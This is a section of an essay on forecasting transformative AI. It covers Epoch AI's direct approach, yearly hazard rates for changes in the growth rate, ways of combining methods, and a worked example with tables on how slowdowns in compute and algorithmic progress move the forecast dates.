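### Spreading the requirement over many orders of magnitude

Cotra's biological anchors use several unrelated estimates to spread the compute requirement over a wide range. Epoch AI's model also spreads it over a wide range, but with a single method called the direct approach. This method estimates how much text an expert judge would have to read to tell an AI's work from a human expert's. If the judge can't tell them apart within the length of a scientific paper, the AI can probably do work of that kind.

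A model's reducible loss is roughly the amount of evidence that an ideal judge gets from each token. The model therefore needs about a tenth of the reducible loss to stay undetected for ten times as many tokens. Under the Chinchilla scaling law for pre-training, which has an exponent of 0.154, that takes 10^(1/0.154), or about 3 million, times as much compute.

The compute estimate is therefore very sensitive to assumptions about the test. Epoch AI's 80% range for the length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which alone spreads the compute requirement over about 13 orders of magnitude. Human judges also need more tokens than ideal ones. Epoch AI guessed about 53 times as many, and called this perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

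Epoch AI then lowered the probability of small compute requirements, because developers had already trained models with about 10²⁵ FLOP without transforming the economy. It also shrank the range toward 10²⁵ FLOP by a factor of 5/7, because developers may find a method that needs less compute than imitating human text almost perfectly. This possibility makes the direct approach closer to an upper limit than a central estimate.

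The model gave these results:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Chance of transformative AI by 2030 | 57% |
| Chance by 2050 | 85% |
| Chance by 2100 | 91% |
| 10% chance by | 2025 |
| 50% chance by | 2029 |
| 90% chance by | 2084 |

The median date is six years after the model's release, but the date by which the chance reaches 90% is 55 years after the median. Compute grows so fast at first that it soon meets many of the possible requirements. Once spending and algorithms approach their limits, growth slows, and the remaining requirements take decades to meet or are never met.

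Epoch AI did not present these dates as its overall view, and it warned that models of this kind can overstate the chance of very late dates. But the wide spread is easier to update than a single requirement. A forecaster who relies on a single requirement has to replace it if AI passes that level without the predicted effects. With a spread, the forecaster only has to remove the part of the range that AI has passed and increase the weight on the rest.

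### A yearly chance of a new growth rate

Caps and wide requirements do not cover changes that come without warning, such as the acceleration after 2010. A simple way to allow for them is to assume a fixed chance h each year that the growth rate changes. The chance that the current rate lasts n years is then

(1 − h)ⁿ

The hard part is choosing h, the yearly chance that the growth rate changes. Growth in training compute has clearly changed pace about twice in 75 years, speeding up around 2010 and slowing around 2018. That implies a yearly chance of about 2.7%, and an 87% chance that today's rate lasts five more years. Counting only the 16 years since 2010 gives a yearly chance of 12.5%, and a 51% chance that today's rate lasts that long. The shorter period starts at a change, which inflates the estimate of h, but the longer one includes decades when computing was a very different industry.

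The method also doesn't predict the direction or size of a change. Near-term limits on money and chips suggest that growth in compute is more likely to slow than to speed up, while AI that helps with research makes faster algorithmic progress more likely. A forecaster therefore needs at least two yearly probabilities, one for a slowdown and one for a speedup. Changes can also affect each other, since disappointing AI products could reduce investment and a surge in ability could increase it.

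### Combining methods that can fail in different ways

A forecaster who doesn't trust any single method can combine several, but this protects against error only if the methods depend on different assumptions. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* uses three methods to estimate the compute that an automated coder needs, based on time horizons, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift. An error in METR's tasks, which are used to measure time horizons, would not affect the revenue estimate. But all three estimates feed into the same model of how compute and research will grow, so an error in that model would move every date in the same direction.

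Each method also depends on judgment calls. METR estimates today's coding uplift at 1.04× to 1.2×, which it considers too low, while estimates from Anthropic's staff averaged 4× in April 2026. Kokotajlo chose 2×, which put an automated coder about 21 months away. With his other estimates unchanged, the wait would be 33 months at 1.2× and 13 months at 4×.

A forecaster who combines several methods should average their probabilities, not their dates. Suppose one method gives 2028 and another gives 2040. Averaging the dates produces 2034, which neither method supports. To average the probabilities, the forecaster takes each method's chance that AI will have reached the milestone by a given year, multiplies it by that method's weight, and adds the results. Repeating this for every year keeps both the early and the late possibilities in the final forecast.

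### Forecasts conditional on a compute path

Another option is to forecast capability for a given projection of compute and let readers choose the projection. Whitfill and colleagues built a web app that converts any projection of future compute or spending into a projection of METR's time horizon. People who disagree about future investment can then use the same forecast, and later readers can replace the projected compute with the actual figures.

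The AI Futures Project's update uses a broader condition, that companies move as fast as is technically feasible. Readers easily forget such conditions. If governments slow AI development, a forecast with that condition cannot be scored, however accurate its technical assumptions were.

Conditional forecasts also don't account for the fact that growth in compute is evidence of how much additional compute improves AI. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if AI stopped improving in useful ways. If compute grows slowly, each additional chip is therefore also likely to achieve less than expected, so the date forecast for slow growth may still be too early.

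### A worked example

Suppose a milestone needs 6 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, a millionfold increase. Training compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, so effective compute grows 15× a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude. If these rates hold, AI reaches the milestone in about 5.1 years (6 ÷ 1.18).

Now suppose that growth in compute falls to 1.5× a year after two years. This is roughly what would happen if spending stopped growing and only the price-performance of chips kept improving. By then effective compute has gained 2.35 orders of magnitude, leaving 3.65. What follows depends on algorithms:

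- **Algorithms keep their pace.** Effective compute grows 1.5 × 3 = 4.5× a year, or 0.65 orders of magnitude. The rest takes 5.6 years, for a total of 7.6.
- **Algorithms slow in proportion.** Compute growth has fallen from 0.70 to 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, about a quarter of its old rate. Algorithmic growth also falls to a quarter, from 0.48 to 0.12. Effective compute now gains only 0.30 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2×. The rest takes 12.3 years, for a total of 14.3.

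Progress could also speed up. If total progress doubled immediately to 2.35 orders of magnitude a year, the milestone would take 2.6 years. A one-off tenfold jump today would remove one of the six orders of magnitude needed and shorten the time to 4.3 years.

The requirement is also uncertain, so the next table shows how long each path takes if the milestone needs 4, 6 or 8 orders of magnitude.

| Path | 4 orders of magnitude | 6 | 8 |
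|---|---|---|---|
| Total progress doubles | 1.7 years | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| One-off tenfold jump | 2.6 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Current trend | 3.4 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Compute slows, algorithms keep their pace | 4.5 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| Compute and algorithms both slow | 7.6 | 14.3 | 21.1 |

A hundredfold error in the requirement moves the forecast date by less than a year if progress doubles, but by almost seven years if compute and algorithms both slow. Uncertainty about the requirement therefore matters most when growth slows.

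To combine the paths, the forecaster gives each one a weight and calculates

chance by year t = sum over all paths of (weight of path × chance that the requirement is no more than the path's gain by year t)

The results below assume that the requirement follows a bell curve centered on 6 orders of magnitude with a standard deviation of 2, which gives it about a two-thirds chance of lying between 4 and 8. The weights are illustrative. The first row puts all the weight on the current trend, and every other row puts 10% on the one-off jump and whatever remains on the current trend.

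| Weight on slowdown | Weight on doubled progress | Algorithms after a slowdown | 10% chance by year | 50% chance by year | 90% chance by year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | – | 2.9 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| 30% | 20% | keep their pace | 2.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| 30% | 20% | slow in proportion | 2.1 | 5.1 | 17.2 |
| 60% | 20% | keep their pace | 2.1 | 5.6 | 10.5 |
| 60% | 20% | slow in proportion | 2.1 | 8.0 | 20.8 |
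| 20% | 50% | slow in proportion | 1.7 | 3.4 | 14.3 |

With a 30% chance of slowdown, the median forecast is close to the simple trend's, because the chances of faster and slower progress roughly cancel. The tails change much more. If algorithms slow with compute, the time needed for a 90% chance of reaching the milestone rises from 7.3 years to 17.2. Publishing only the median would hide nearly all the effect of the possible slowdown. Even if doubled progress has a 50% chance, there is a one-in-ten chance that the milestone takes more than 14 years.

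The assumption about algorithms matters so much because they supply most of the growth that remains after compute slows. Compute growing at 1.5× a year adds only 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, while algorithms at their old pace add 0.48. With a 60% chance of slowdown, assuming that algorithms slow too moves the median from 5.6 to 8.0 years and the 90% date from 10.5 to 20.8 years.

The truth may lie between the two cases. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labor to their model:

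growth in algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × [(1 − α) × growth in experimental compute + α × growth in labor]

Here λ ÷ β is how strongly growth in research inputs raises growth in algorithms, and α is labor's share of research. Suppose that α is one half and that labor and experimental compute grow at the same rate before the slowdown. If labor then keeps growing at its old rate, perhaps because AI systems do more of the research, algorithmic growth falls by about 37% instead of three quarters, and the milestone arrives in 9.7 years. The date therefore depends partly on whether AI researchers can make up for missing experiments, which the evidence has not settled.

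### Naming in advance what would change the forecast

The weights are useful only if the forecaster updates them, and surprising results are easy to explain away afterward. Christiano avoided this by writing down, before any AI had won an olympiad medal, what he would conclude if one did. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* similarly separated results that might cause excitement from results that would reveal something new. AI had already solved four of the six problems in 2024, so another performance at that level would have added little information.

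A good indicator has a fixed date, a number, and different expected values on different paths. For the example above, a forecaster at the end of 2026 could name these:

- **The largest training run.** At 5× a year from Grok 4's total in July 2025, the largest run should be about 5×10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Secrecy weakens this indicator, because a developer may not disclose a larger run.
- **Computing power of AI chips sold.** Sales have been growing about 2.5× a year. A fall toward 1.5× would suggest that spending has stopped growing, but one weak quarter could be a lull between generations of chips. The forecaster should wait for a full year of data that includes a new generation.
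- **The public capability frontier.** The best score on Epoch AI's index was 166 in September 2026. At 14 points a year it would reach 180 a year later, and at twice that pace it would reach 194. A result near 187 would leave the question open.
- **Audits inside AI companies.** A second study like METR's at Anthropic could show whether the doubled pace has lasted, particularly if it covered a different company.

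The forecaster can then update the weights according to how much more likely the observed result is under one path than another. Suppose doubled progress has a weight of 20% and all other paths together have 80%, or odds of one to four. If the index reaches a score four times as likely under doubled progress as under the other paths, the odds become even and the weight on doubled progress rises to 50%.

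The most important assumption in the example, whether algorithms keep improving at the same pace when compute slows, is also the slowest to test. One year after compute slows, effective compute would have grown 4.5× if algorithmic progress kept its pace and about 2× if it slowed in proportion. Existing estimates of algorithmic progress differ by more than the gap between these two cases. After three years, the gap would be almost twelvefold and much easier to detect. For the first year or two of a slowdown, forecasters should therefore give weight to both possibilities, including the long tail that follows from slower algorithmic progress.
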